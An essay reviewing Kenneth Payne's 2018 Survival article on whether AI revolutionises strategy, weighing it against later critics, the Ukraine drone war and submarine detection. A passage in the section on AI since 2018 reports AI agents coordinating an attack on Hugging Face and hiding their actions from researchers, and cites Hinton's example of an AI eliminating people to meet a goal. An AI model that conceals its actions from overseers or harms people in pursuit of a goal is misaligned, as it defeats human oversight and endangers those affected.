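# Kenneth Payne's "Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?" (2018)

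## The article, its author and its setting

Kenneth Payne's *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018) is a journal article about how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect strategy, which here means the use or threat of force to reach political ends against an opponent who is doing the same. It appeared online on 18 September 2018 and in the October–November 2018 issue of *Survival* (volume 60, number 5, pages 7–32). The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research charity with offices in London, Washington, Manama and Singapore, publishes *Survival* every two months, according to Routledge's *Survival 60.5* (2018).

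Payne asked whether AI amounts to a revolution in strategic affairs, and compared it with nuclear weapons to find out. Some people in the Pentagon already favoured the comparison and called AI a "third offset". The first offset was nuclear weapons, which made up for the Soviet Union's advantage in conventional arms, and the second was information technology, which served a similar purpose from the 1970s. Payne found little academic writing on AI and strategy, and thought a careful comparison with nuclear weapons would yield some insight without the usual hyperbole.

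Payne answers that AI may prove the more revolutionary of the two. By a revolution he means a change in the kind of mind that makes strategy, which is a stricter test than a change in weapons or tactics. His confidence varies. Early on, he makes a conditional claim, which is easier to defend, that AI "may warrant the tag" if it really does depart from human psychology. In the last paragraph he refers to the feature that makes it "so revolutionary", although his closing sentence goes back to "may".

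Payne's title shares a phrase with Lawrence Freedman's *The revolution in strategic affairs* (1998), an 87-page paper for the same institute. It covered the precision weapons and information technology of the 1990s, which Freedman doubted would transform the nature of war. Payne does not cite the paper, though his notes cite Freedman's history of nuclear strategy.

### Payne's career and books

In 2018 Payne was a senior lecturer in the School of Security Studies at King's College London and had written three books on strategy and psychology. He had earlier been a BBC journalist, according to Hurst's *Kenneth Payne*, an author page from one of his publishers. By the time the Carnegie Council (2021) interviewed him, he was a reader, the British rank just below professor. The interviewer also called him a political psychologist, which is probably the best short description of how he thinks.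 King's College London's *Professor Kenneth Payne* now lists him as Professor of Strategy. He is also a senior associate fellow at RUSI, a London defence institute, and advises the UK Parliament's Defence Committee on AI, according to RUSI's profile, *Professor Kenneth Payne*.

The *Survival* article is one of several works by Payne on AI and strategy. In 2016 he and Kareem Ayoub, a medical student and AI researcher at Oxford, published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. Payne cites it for the view that AI will be useful both at the tactical level, where the fighting happens, and at the strategic level, where leaders decide what to fight for and how far to go. His book *Strategy, Evolution and War* (2018) traced strategy from apes and early humans to thinking machines. *I, Warbot* (2021) covered the near-future battlefield and the prospects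 for a creative artificial strategist. In 2023 he gave a talk on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, summarises the talk as an outline of how such models could affect strategy, given that they can interpret and anticipate human decision-makers. In 2026 he published an experiment with LLMs in simulated nuclear crises.

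### AI in 2018 and since

Much of the evidence Payne had in 2018 came from games and simulators. Programs had won at Go, a board game with too many possible sequences of moves for a machine to search them all, and at poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. Another had outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated air combat. Payne credits much of the recent progress to deep learning, a method loosely modelled on the brain in which layers of artificial neurons learn from data. However, the air-combat study in his notes used a different technique, described in its title as "genetic fuzzy".

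Some military uses of AI were already routine. Weapons-guidance systems made decisions without human input once somebody had set the limits of the engagement, and intelligence agencies could use algorithms to look for patterns in large amounts of data. But unmanned aircraft that could fly by themselves could not carry out the complex missions of a piloted aircraft, and robots were clumsy on uneven ground. AI in general was "rather narrow and brittle", good at the task it was built for but poor at adapting to a new one. Payne also acknowledged the sceptics' point that earlier periods of enthusiasm for AI had ended in stagnation.

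Payne expected tactical uses first, because a program that flies a fighter has fairly clear data and a fairly clear reward function (the score it is designed to maximise), while a cabinet deciding whether to go to war has neither. He thought that AI would nevertheless reach leaders in time as an "oracle", a system that works through vast datasets, tests accepted wisdom and identifies an enemy's weak spots. He warned that it would have considerable shortcomings for a long while. Its appeal was that groupthink, excessive optimism and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) would not affect it. That was a reasonable guess about a machine built to win at Go, but it is a much bolder one about language models, which learn from human writing and which the article does not mention.

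The description "narrow and brittle" no longer fits the leading systems. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes how hundreds of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) carried out a coordinated attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Ma's account, the agents had worked out how to collaborate and had hidden their actions from human researchers. Two months later, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

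Expert opinion has also changed, including that of one researcher Payne cited. In his conclusion, Payne contrasted Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who saw great peril for humanity, with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. He reported that the two researchers thought AI was a limited threat because progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of a human mind, had been faltering. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind deep learning, left Google in 2023. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported his announcement that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, which describes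 a talk that May, one thing that impressed him was that many copies of a model can share whatever any one of them learns, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

Hinton has since put the odds that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the figure is "not grounded on science". In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was warning of a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that the figure is one man's judgement with no measurement behind it, but it is more than enough to show that Payne's line-up of experts is out of date.

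The change weakens Payne's case less than one might expect. He wrote that the shift in strategy would come "regardless of the timescale", and that machines pursuing human goals would begin to transform military affairs long before any machine had hostile goals of its own. He had also recognised the kind of failure that now worries Hinton. In an example of Hinton's that Ma reports, a moderately intelligent AI ordered to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. Payne treats such cases as a version of the principal–agent problem, the risk that someone or something acting for you does not do what you want. He named two causes, a poorly specified order and an agent that develops "its own subordinate motivations" while trying to carry the order out. His view that hostile machines were a distant concern has dated. He saw "no credible, imminent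 prospect" of a malign machine, and described an AGI with incompatible goals as a distant spectre.

### The strategic terms

Payne wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, most of which comes from the Cold War.

Deterrence by punishment means dissuading an attacker by threatening retaliation. In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration said it would back up local defences in Europe with "massive retaliatory power", meaning nuclear weapons, because the NATO allies could not afford enough conventional forces to offset the Soviet build-up. Morgan (2012), in *Dancing with the Bear*, notes that critics quickly questioned whether Moscow would believe that the United States would answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union had them too. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail. The Atlantic Council quotes the political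 scientist John Mearsheimer, who says denial works by persuading an enemy that he "will not attain his goals on the battlefield". A state that hides its missiles or puts them under thick concrete is practising denial, because the enemy can no longer count on destroying them.

Second strike is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. Payne also uses them in his best illustration of how a tactical machine can have strategic consequences. He imagines shoals of underwater robots, sensitive to tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field, waiting at bottlenecks in the ocean. If the robots made submarines hard to conceal, a nuclear power could no longer be sure that it could retaliate.

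Escalation is a marked increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In *On Escalation*, the American strategist Herman Kahn pictured it as a ladder of 44 rungs, with choices to make at each one before climbing further. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, explains that the rungs ran from manoeuvring short of a crisis to nuclear exchanges that would destroy civilisation, and that about two dozen of them lay above the first use of a nuclear weapon. One of those was a warning detonation that kills nobody. The ladder implies that a nuclear war could stop before reaching the top.

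Escalation dominance is the ability to move a conflict to a higher level where the opponent cannot or will not compete. In 1991, as a coalition prepared to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, hinted at a nuclear response if Iraq used chemical weapons. According to Morgan, Saddam Hussein held his chemical weapons back, presumably because Iraq could not compete at that level. But US nuclear superiority did not stop Saddam from escalating in another way, by firing Scud missiles at Israel, which threatened to widen the war and split the coalition. Fitzsimmons doubts the idea more generally, because the weaker side may care far more about the outcome and accept risks that the stronger side will not.

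The offence–defence balance describes whether the available technology makes attacking easier or harder than defending. In Payne's view, nuclear weapons heavily favour the defender, provided the weapons can survive a first strike. Even North Korea's crude arsenal can deter much more sophisticated opponents.

### The argument in outline

Payne's central claim is that AI is radical because it could take over some strategic judgement without sharing the emotions and habits of mind that evolution and culture have given humans. He thinks this is perhaps also its greatest risk. Earlier military technologies, including the atomic bomb, changed how people fought but left strategy to human minds. He lists four effects. First, AI will change balances of power, because a small lead in the speed and accuracy of decisions can become dominance on the battlefield. Second, it will change the risks of using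 force. A state afraid of casualties may fight more readily once machines take the losses, and some would-be aggressors may hesitate for the same reason. Third, it should favour the attacker, who has the initiative and whose machines would be free of loss aversion, the human tendency to value what one holds above an equal gain and to gamble more when losing. Fourth, states will use it at every level of violence, from the smallest clash to thermonuclear war. No clear line will limit its use in the way that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has developed since 1945, separates nuclear from conventional arms. Under this fourth heading, Payne warns against automating escalation, since two opponents who both rely on fast machines will each have a reason not to wait for a human decision.

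## Is AI more revolutionary than nuclear weapons?

Payne does not set out his central argument in steps, but it comes down to three premises.

1. Strategy is at bottom human psychology. People judge risk, resolve and intentions without knowing enough, and the outcome depends on how they do it.
2. Earlier weapons, nuclear ones included, changed the character of war but left those judgements to human minds.
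3. AI can make or shape such judgements without an evolved, embodied and social mind.

If all three are true, AI can change something that nuclear weapons did not, even if it is no more destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

Payne thinks two great revolutions may be enough for a study of strategy, whereas the futurist Alvin Toffler counted three, in agriculture, industry and information. In the first of Payne's revolutions, some 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* developed language, self-reflection, empathy and a rich social life, which are the foundations of human strategy. The second is happening now, as strategy moves beyond purely biological intelligence. The inventions in between, from the war chariot and the composite bow to steam and tanks, had only a modest effect on strategy by this measure, since surprise and the concentration of forces remained useful.

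### The dispute over the bomb

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist and leading interpreter of the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, apparently declared on hearing about the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne disagrees. The scale of the destruction raised new questions about what to target and when, but states were still trying to use violence for a purpose in difficult and uncertain circumstances. They worried about misperception and human error, as strategists always had.

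The political scientist Robert Jervis thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary. If two states that each have a secure second strike fight a limited war, the loser can still destroy the winner at any moment, so neither can know beforehand that the war will stay limited. Winning on the battlefield no longer protects either side. Both therefore have reason to avoid even minor provocations, and war between them becomes very unlikely. Jervis contrasted this view with that of the "conventionalists", who held that nuclear weapons had changed little. They still saw a ladder of escalation, and some thought that even an all-out exchange would have a victor, the side that came out relatively stronger.

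Payne accepts that nuclear weapons made retaliation far more potent, but he calls it "moot" whether that amounts to a military revolution. Denial was still possible through hardening and concealment, and one side might still frighten the other into backing down by threatening to escalate. Punishment was not new, although the bomb made it much more important.

His point about hardening is weaker than it looks. A missile silo that survives an attack does frustrate the attacker, but the missile inside is there to retaliate, so this kind of hardening helps create the mutual vulnerability on which Jervis built his case.

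Jervis and Payne also mean different things by a revolution. Jervis was asking what states can still achieve by going to war, while Payne is asking what sort of mind makes the decision. Jervis, whom Payne acknowledges as a leading theorist of psychology, could have agreed with nearly everything Payne writes about it, and his own case for deterrence relied on nobody being able to predict how frightened leaders will behave. Payne calls AI more revolutionary than nuclear weapons because bombs do not make decisions, but nuclear weapons are still well ahead by Jervis's standard. Payne's claim about earlier weapons therefore holds largely because of how he defines a revolution, and his argument depends on what AI can do.

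### What the Cuban Missile Crisis shows

In the 1950s and 1960s some theorists tried to make nuclear strategy "rational". They used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out how a state could apply measured force without overreacting or miscalculating. Payne thinks this more systematic approach had benefits, including more robust arms control. But the theorists assumed that leaders understood the stakes and could control events.

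Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, failed to anticipate how the United States would respond when he placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers known as ExComm had to decide what to do. Payne describes Kennedy as deliberate and calculating, but says his behaviour "bore little relation to abstract rationality". He draws on Robert Kennedy's memoir and the tapes of ExComm's meetings, in which he finds people trying to work out what to do while confused and afraid.

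Some events were outside the leaders' control. At the height of the crisis, the US Air Force tested an intercontinental missile at its Vandenberg base in California. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* treats the test as a failure of mission command, the principle that subordinates should carry out the spirit of a commander's intentions.

Payne argues that human psychology "is not necessarily a weakness" in strategy, and the Cuban missile crisis partly supports him. The thought of nuclear war seems to have made leaders on both sides more cautious, but human psychology also produced Khrushchev's original misjudgement. A single crisis that ended well cannot show that people who fear war make safer decisions than machines that feel no fear. It does show that people still made the decisions when the weapons were nuclear, which is all Payne needs for this part of his argument.

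### What the two technologies share

Payne finds several parallels between AI and nuclear weapons. Both need highly technical expertise, and a few states are well ahead of the others. Both could change strategy and society quickly, and people have feared that either might cause an apocalypse. He also lists secrecy, which he says limits public debate. That parallel was poor in 2018, because by his own account AI researchers were keen to publish and an interested public could keep up reasonably well.

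AI research differs from the development of nuclear weapons mainly in who does it and what it is for. States developed the bomb through large, covert programmes with a specific goal. Private companies and universities do much of the work on AI, often in fields such as healthcare or internet search. Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, but a weapon also required highly enriched fuel, warheads and missiles, so governments could distinguish to some extent between civilian and military uses. Payne sees no comparable distinction in AI. A program that makes good decisions in complex and ambiguous situations is useful to both a hospital and an army, and its designers cannot keep it out of military hands by refusing to work for the military.

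Arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. States eventually learned to monitor the large industrial plants needed to make nuclear weapons, but Payne expects them to keep struggling even to define military AI, let alone check who has it. He thinks norms will develop after the technology, and law later still.

The ethical problems differ as well. Nuclear deterrence relies on a credible threat to kill huge numbers of civilians. With AI, people worry more about control and accountability. Soldiers often fudge the hardest moral choices and justify them afterwards, whereas Payne thought a machine would need its rules in advance. That is true of a program with hand-written rules, but less true of a language model, which can act on a vague instruction.

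All this suggests that AI will be harder to regulate than the bomb. It doesn't show that AI can do a strategist's thinking.

### Can a machine do the judging?

Payne gives the example of wounded prestige, where a leader whose country has been insulted may want to fight over something that hardly mattered the day before. People also often realize how much they want something only once fighting has started. A machine without a human concern for prestige might respond differently, though Payne does not claim to know what would shape its choices instead. He also admits that even the best AI of 2018 was poor at putting information into context as people do, partly because it lacked the biological foundations that give human decisions much of their meaning.

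Payne sometimes argues that AI might shape strategy by advising the people who make it, and sometimes makes the stronger claim that AI might make the decisions itself. The weaker claim is enough to distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, which cannot give advice.

Many military writers hold that technology changes the character of war but never its nature. Wing Commander Morton defends that position in *Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War*, published in a Royal Air Force journal. She argues that violence, chance and friction will endure as long as humans direct wars and program the machines, and that politicians are unlikely to give up control. But she also accepts that war gets its nature from human beings, and that it would be reasonable to expect a fundamental change if machines replaced them. Payne could agree with every step, but he and Morton differ over how long humans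 will really be in charge, which Clausewitz's theory of war cannot settle.

#### Cheap prediction and human judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), by an economist and a political scientist at the University of Toronto, gives a more practical reason to expect that people will keep making the important decisions. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as the identity of a vehicle in a photograph or the next move in a game of Go. Judgement means deciding what is worth having and what to give up for it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which should raise the demand for judgement, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper.

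They expect the effect to vary with the task, depending on how much good data exists and how clearly someone can state the goal in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goal** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

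*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, many policymakers had assumed that automated systems could replace human soldiers. History partly supports the paper's conclusion. Industrial machinery took over much of the work of moving and firing, and digital networks took over much of the work of collecting and passing on information, but each time the need for human labour grew elsewhere in the process. If one side's AI becomes good at solving a particular problem, a clever opponent will also change the problem by poisoning the data, spreading disinformation or presenting targets that are morally harder to attack.

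Lindsay (2023) criticises the hopes for military AI more bluntly, joking that war at machine speed will always be ten years away. He points out that armed forces have come to rely more on information systems over the past half-century, while their coordination problems and frustration in long wars have grown. Better models do not refute his argument, because the problems he describes are organisational.

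Payne already concedes that an artificial strategist can succeed only if it interprets and carries out human wishes, so people must still supply the wishes. But Goldfarb and Lindsay's definitions leave more room for his argument than their table suggests. They define prediction as filling in missing information, which includes estimating whether an enemy will back down. Such estimates are close to the centre of what Payne means by strategy. If a president decides what is worth fighting for, and a machine predicts that the other side is bluffing, the prediction has shaped her decision even though she made the judgement.

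People may also fail to supply the judgement that has become so valuable. Johnson reviews research on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for information and checking it. People are slow to trust an algorithm, but once it has proved reliable they tend to keep trusting it despite evidence that it is wrong. Having a human in the loop does not seem to prevent this, since people make less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do in a group. US Army investigators found that automation bias was a factor when Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. Training people about the bias reduces some of these errors.

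In a later article, Johnson argues that AI cannot safely complement commanders' understanding of a strategic situation, let alone replace it, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important throughout the chain of command. This is a good argument for how armed forces should use AI, but it gives little assurance that they will use it that way. In *Promise or peril*, McCauley (2026) argues that the spread of AI tools for decision support could fundamentally alter calculations about violence and targeting, and therefore the thresholds of warfare. If so, the weaker version of Payne's claim holds even when people still formally make every decision.

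#### Inference to the best explanation

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make an objection that would defeat both versions if it were right. They argue that war requires abduction, or reasoning from incomplete evidence to the explanation that best fits it, whereas machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. Suppose an enemy column halts ten miles short of a river. It may be out of fuel or a decoy, or its government may have opened secret talks. Counting how often columns have halted before will not tell a commander which explanation is true this time. Hunter and Bowen say that one kind of logic cannot replace the other, so more data and computing power will not help, in tactics or in strategy.

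Hunter and Bowen also raise undecidability, the mathematical result that no procedure can correctly answer certain yes-or-no problems in every case. In their notes, they complain that Payne mentions the relevant proofs by Gödel and Turing in *I, Warbot* without explaining how AI would get round them. But human generals can't get round them either. They make do with good-enough guesses, and the proofs don't prevent a machine from doing the same.

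Hunter and Bowen's argument about abduction is more serious, but they confuse how a system learns with what it can do once it has learned. A language model learns by finding patterns in a vast number of examples, but that does not mean it can only extrapolate from them. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can look at a program that keeps crashing, suggest several causes, devise a test for each and rule out the causes that fail, which is inference to the best explanation by any ordinary standard. Anthropic also says Claude helped to find a new enzyme system in DNA data, which is hard to describe as mere repetition of past cases. More data and computing power, together with better training, have achieved a good deal of what Hunter and Bowen said they could not.

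A narrower objection about war still holds. A general cannot rerun a battle to check a diagnosis, as a programmer can rerun a program, and an enemy, unlike a bug, can plant false clues. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), writing at the US Army War College, agrees that commanders must often reason abductively, but he would have machines sort data, detect anomalies and produce candidate explanations. Soldiers would then work out what these mean, develop hypotheses about the enemy's intentions and decide how to act. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. An enemy's intention is a mystery in this sense, and even the outcome may not show whether the reasoning was sound, since a failed plan may have been the best one available.

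Pfaff wants commanders to keep the final judgement, so he gives little support to the stronger version of Payne's claim. But his account largely undermines the idea that machines cannot take part in this kind of reasoning at all. Whoever supplies the list of explanations strongly influences the choice, particularly when time is short. Experiments, including Payne's own with language models, can now test whether machines can also choose well against a deceptive enemy.

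This answer to Hunter and Bowen also weakens Payne's argument. Language models reason as well as they do largely because they learned from human writing, including what people have written about fear, honour and war. The article ends with the prospect of an intelligence "neither embodied nor encultured". A language model has no body, but it has learned from more human culture than any person could read. The machines best able to do what Payne predicted are therefore less alien than the ones he had in mind, and the gap between AI and nuclear weapons, as he measures it, is narrower than he thought. A gap remains because a system can write fluently about fear without having anything to lose.

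### Who cites the article

Several of these critics were arguing against ideas that Payne shares rather than the *Survival* article itself. Hunter and Bowen cite his 2016 article with Kareem Ayoub and his books *Strategy, Evolution and War* and *I, Warbot*, but not the 2018 article. They criticise the "military AI optimist", a label that fits Payne's view of machines' future abilities more closely than his view of the possible consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay's 2020 essay does not mention him in its 24 notes.

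Johnson draws on the 2016 article when he discusses AI's uncertain effects at the strategic level. He also draws on a 2019 piece by Payne and David Whetham when he discusses the danger that AI will tempt commanders to act confidently when they should be cautious.

Anthony King, who writes on command and urban warfare, lists the *Survival* article in the bibliography of a 2024 article, along with the same two books. King's College London submitted Payne's article to REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities.

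## Who gains power, and does AI favour the attacker?

Most of Payne's predictions about power, risk and attack require only that machines be fast, accurate and expendable, not that they have alien minds. Recent wars can therefore partly test these predictions.

### The best algorithm and the rest

Payne thinks a small lead in AI can bring a decisive victory. He does not explain how, but a small lead can grow during a battle. If one side's machines find targets a little sooner and hit them a little more often, the other side has fewer machines left to shoot back, and the gap widens with each exchange. Other things being equal, Payne expects the best algorithm to beat all the rest, whereas even a crude nuclear arsenal still deters.

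Payne also thinks nobody will know before a war whose AI is better. Two governments can then both believe they are ahead and refuse to back down in a crisis, even though one of them would have backed down if it had known it was behind. If AI quickly overtook older kinds of military force, power now spread among several states could pass to one of them with "unprecedented speed", and rivals who saw this coming might take great risks to prevent it. He expects the gains to go to advanced industrial societies such as the United States, Europe and perhaps China.

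Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which Payne cites. He compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made many different machines possible. How much a state gains from such a technology depends on whether its armed forces can reorganise around it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Payne's proviso that other things are equal therefore matters a great deal, since Britain had the technology first and still lost the lead.

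Horowitz thinks the size of a leading country's advantage will depend on how fast military AI spreads. If it is closely related to civilian AI, companies and governments in many countries will copy it, and armed forces of similar quality may compete on numbers again. An early leader could stay ahead for longer if the most important systems have no civilian counterpart, as with software that coordinates a whole battle, or if few countries can afford the computing power to train them. He agrees with Payne that governments will struggle to measure their rivals' progress in either case, and adds that they will tend to assume the worst.

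Drone warfare in Ukraine looks much more like the case of rapid spread. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, reports in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) that Ukraine is ahead in some areas and Russia in others. The best system may be mediocre two months later, and he says new designs sometimes reach the front within days. He says the decisive advantage lies in turning combat experience into the next version faster than the enemy does.

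Adoption has also been uneven in the way Horowitz's theory would suggest. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, estimate that Ukraine produced four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025. By mid-2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 it had ordered through its new programme for cheap drones. Part of the difference is that Ukraine is fighting for its survival. Zagorodnyuk also points out that American contractors often keep control of software and maintenance data, which limits what soldiers can repair or change. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise argues that organisation, culture and doctrine, as well as the technology itself, will shape AI's effect on the military balance.

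This evidence counts against the idea that a small technical lead is enough, but it does not refute Payne. As Zagorodnyuk says, humans still provide most of the intelligence in Ukraine's drone war, so the war is mainly a test of cheap precision weapons. An AI that could plan and run a whole campaign might still give its owner the kind of lead Payne describes, especially if only two or three countries could afford to build one.

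### Cheaper wars and dependent allies

A government that would like to defend a small neighbour but expects to lose a thousand soldiers doing it may well stay out, and a would-be invader can count on that. If the government could send machines instead, the invader would have to reconsider. But the same government might also start a war it would once have avoided because too many of its soldiers would die. Payne leaves the net effect open because reducing the risk to soldiers makes both deterrence and aggression more likely, and which prevails depends on who has the machines and what they want.

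Payne thought that states averse to casualties were the most likely to field AI. Horowitz thinks dictators would be tempted too, because a ruler who distrusts his own people would want to depend on fewer of them to fight.

Both sides in Ukraine have machines to fight with, and soldiers are still dying. The Wall Street Journal quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that Russia suffered some 35,000 casualties a month in 2026 while recruiting only about 27,000 men. Drones cause most of the casualties near the front. So the prospect of losing few soldiers, and the temptation to go to war that comes with it, applies mainly to a state whose opponent lacks comparable machines. A leader who expects to lose few soldiers but misjudges the opponent's machines will have made the miscalculation that Payne feared.

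Alliances could suffer too. An ally without advanced AI might refuse to join an operation that put its own soldiers at risk but was fairly safe for the leading power. Payne suggests that such allies could become client states that make an operation look legitimate but contribute no forces. Some might be content to disarm under what he calls a "Pax AI". Countries that fell behind could also band together against the leader, although he thinks the leader's technical edge would make that difficult.

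Horowitz is more hopeful about middle powers. Australia, Canada and many European countries have plenty of capital but trouble finding recruits, so they have good reason to invest in machines that replace people. Ukraine depends on Western aid, but it has gone further than a client could in Payne's account. According to Zagorodnyuk, American forces are studying Ukraine's methods against drone attacks and in some cases using them to protect US installations in the Middle East.

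Ukraine still relies on other countries for some essentials. Nearly all Ukrainian drones contained Chinese components in the first year of the war, and Horowitz and colleagues put the share at around 38% by 2025. They also list Starlink, the American satellite internet service, as a supplier whose reliability is in doubt. Allies may therefore become clients of whoever makes the parts and runs the networks, even if they write their own excellent software.

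### Does the initiative win?

Payne gives two reasons for expecting AI to favour the attacker. A real war can test only one of them, which is that the attacker has the initiative. The attacker chooses when and where to strike, and Payne thinks that with mature AI this alone might be enough to overwhelm the defence.

In Ukraine, speed and precision have so far done more to stop ground advances than to help them. Zagorodnyuk describes a Ukrainian system called Delta, which combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture of the battlefield. The time between seeing a target and hitting it has fallen to minutes, sometimes seconds. An army that gathers for a large assault is therefore likely to suffer heavy losses before it meets the enemy's ground forces. Russia has largely given up big formations and now sends small groups, often only a handful of soldiers.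 Zagorodnyuk concludes that the new technology favours defence, unlike earlier revolutions in military affairs, but says this may not last.

Some evidence suggests that drones can also help the attacker. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, in large part because it had expanded its drone operations. Its drones struck Russian radar, electronic-warfare sites and supply routes, which made it harder for Russian troops to see, communicate and move. In May, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine retook more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023. But Horowitz and colleagues call the gains small, and think the advances make it easier for Ukraine to sustain its defence.

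Whether AI favours the attacker depends largely on what counts as attack. Drones make it hard to take ground but fairly easy to destroy things far behind the front. Russia has recently launched almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night, partly to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. When 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones themselves. Payne's argument is stronger if he means this kind of bombardment than if he means invasion, because an invader eventually has to move soldiers across ground that drones make hard to take.

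Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, scholars had questioned whether drones favour the attacker. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2021) studied the civil wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and found that drones had not given the attacker an advantage. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara and colleagues (2022) explain that drones are vulnerable to attack, need costly equipment and trained operators, and can fail against an enemy that hides its forces. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues add that most writing on new technologies has assumed an offensive advantage without testing for one.

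The earlier work stressed how well forces on the ground could hide. In Ukraine, defenders have benefited because attackers cannot hide. These different conditions led to a similar result, which suggests that no general rule connects better sensors with successful attack. Horowitz makes a comparable point about the machine gun, which helped the offence when only one side had it. Once both sides had machine guns and barbed wire, the guns helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

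Payne could reply that he was writing about mature AI, which Ukraine does not have. For example, one Ukrainian drone, the TFL-1, can continue to a target by itself if it loses its data link, but a human chooses the target first. This reply is a fair defence of his forecast but a weaker defence of his reasoning, because he based the forecast on speed and precision, and both have increased enormously in Ukraine without giving the attacker a general advantage.

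### Machines without loss aversion

Payne's other reason is loss aversion. Suppose a general has an even chance of capturing a province worth 100 points and an even chance of failing and losing forces worth 80. On average the attack gains 10 points, half of 100 minus half of 80. If the general weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains, a figure chosen only for illustration, the forces count as 160 and the attack looks like an average loss of 30. The general would not attack, but a machine that weighed gains and losses equally would.

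The defender already holds the province, so losing it counts as 200 to him, and he will accept greater losses to keep it than the attacker will to take it. People also gamble more when they are losing. Many would choose an even chance of losing 100 or nothing over a certain loss of 50, though the average loss is the same. But many would choose a certain gain of 50 over an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing. A defender facing defeat may therefore fight on when an attacker who has already gained something would stop.

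Payne finds the same psychology in Clausewitz, who thought defence was the stronger form of war and wrote that attacks reach a "culminating point", after which the attacker is too weak to continue. An AI would not value what it holds more than what it wants, so Payne expects defenders to lose this psychological advantage.

But a machine advising the attacker does not make a human defender less stubborn. It removes only the attacker's caution, which should lead to more attacks without making them much more likely to succeed. The defender loses that extra resolve only by handing decisions to a machine too, and even then the two sides are merely level.

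Payne concedes that an artificial strategist also has to serve human wishes. If a government values its own province at 200, its machine has to defend the province on that basis. A machine without loss aversion would give up territory that its owners wanted to keep, which makes it a bad agent for the defender rather than a good weapon for the attacker. Language models may well have picked up loss aversion from the human writing they learn from, and researchers can test this in simulated crises.

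### Can submarines still hide?

If AI could find missile submarines, it would help an attacker far more than any drone over a trench would. The underwater robots Payne describes would have to detect submarines magnetically, so their detection range matters a great deal.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, puts the range for detecting submarines magnetically at about one kilometre and mentions claims that new quantum sensors could reach six. But the signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 216 times as sensitive to detect a submarine six times as far away. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at MIT, calculates that a tenfold improvement in sensitivity would only slightly more than double the range.

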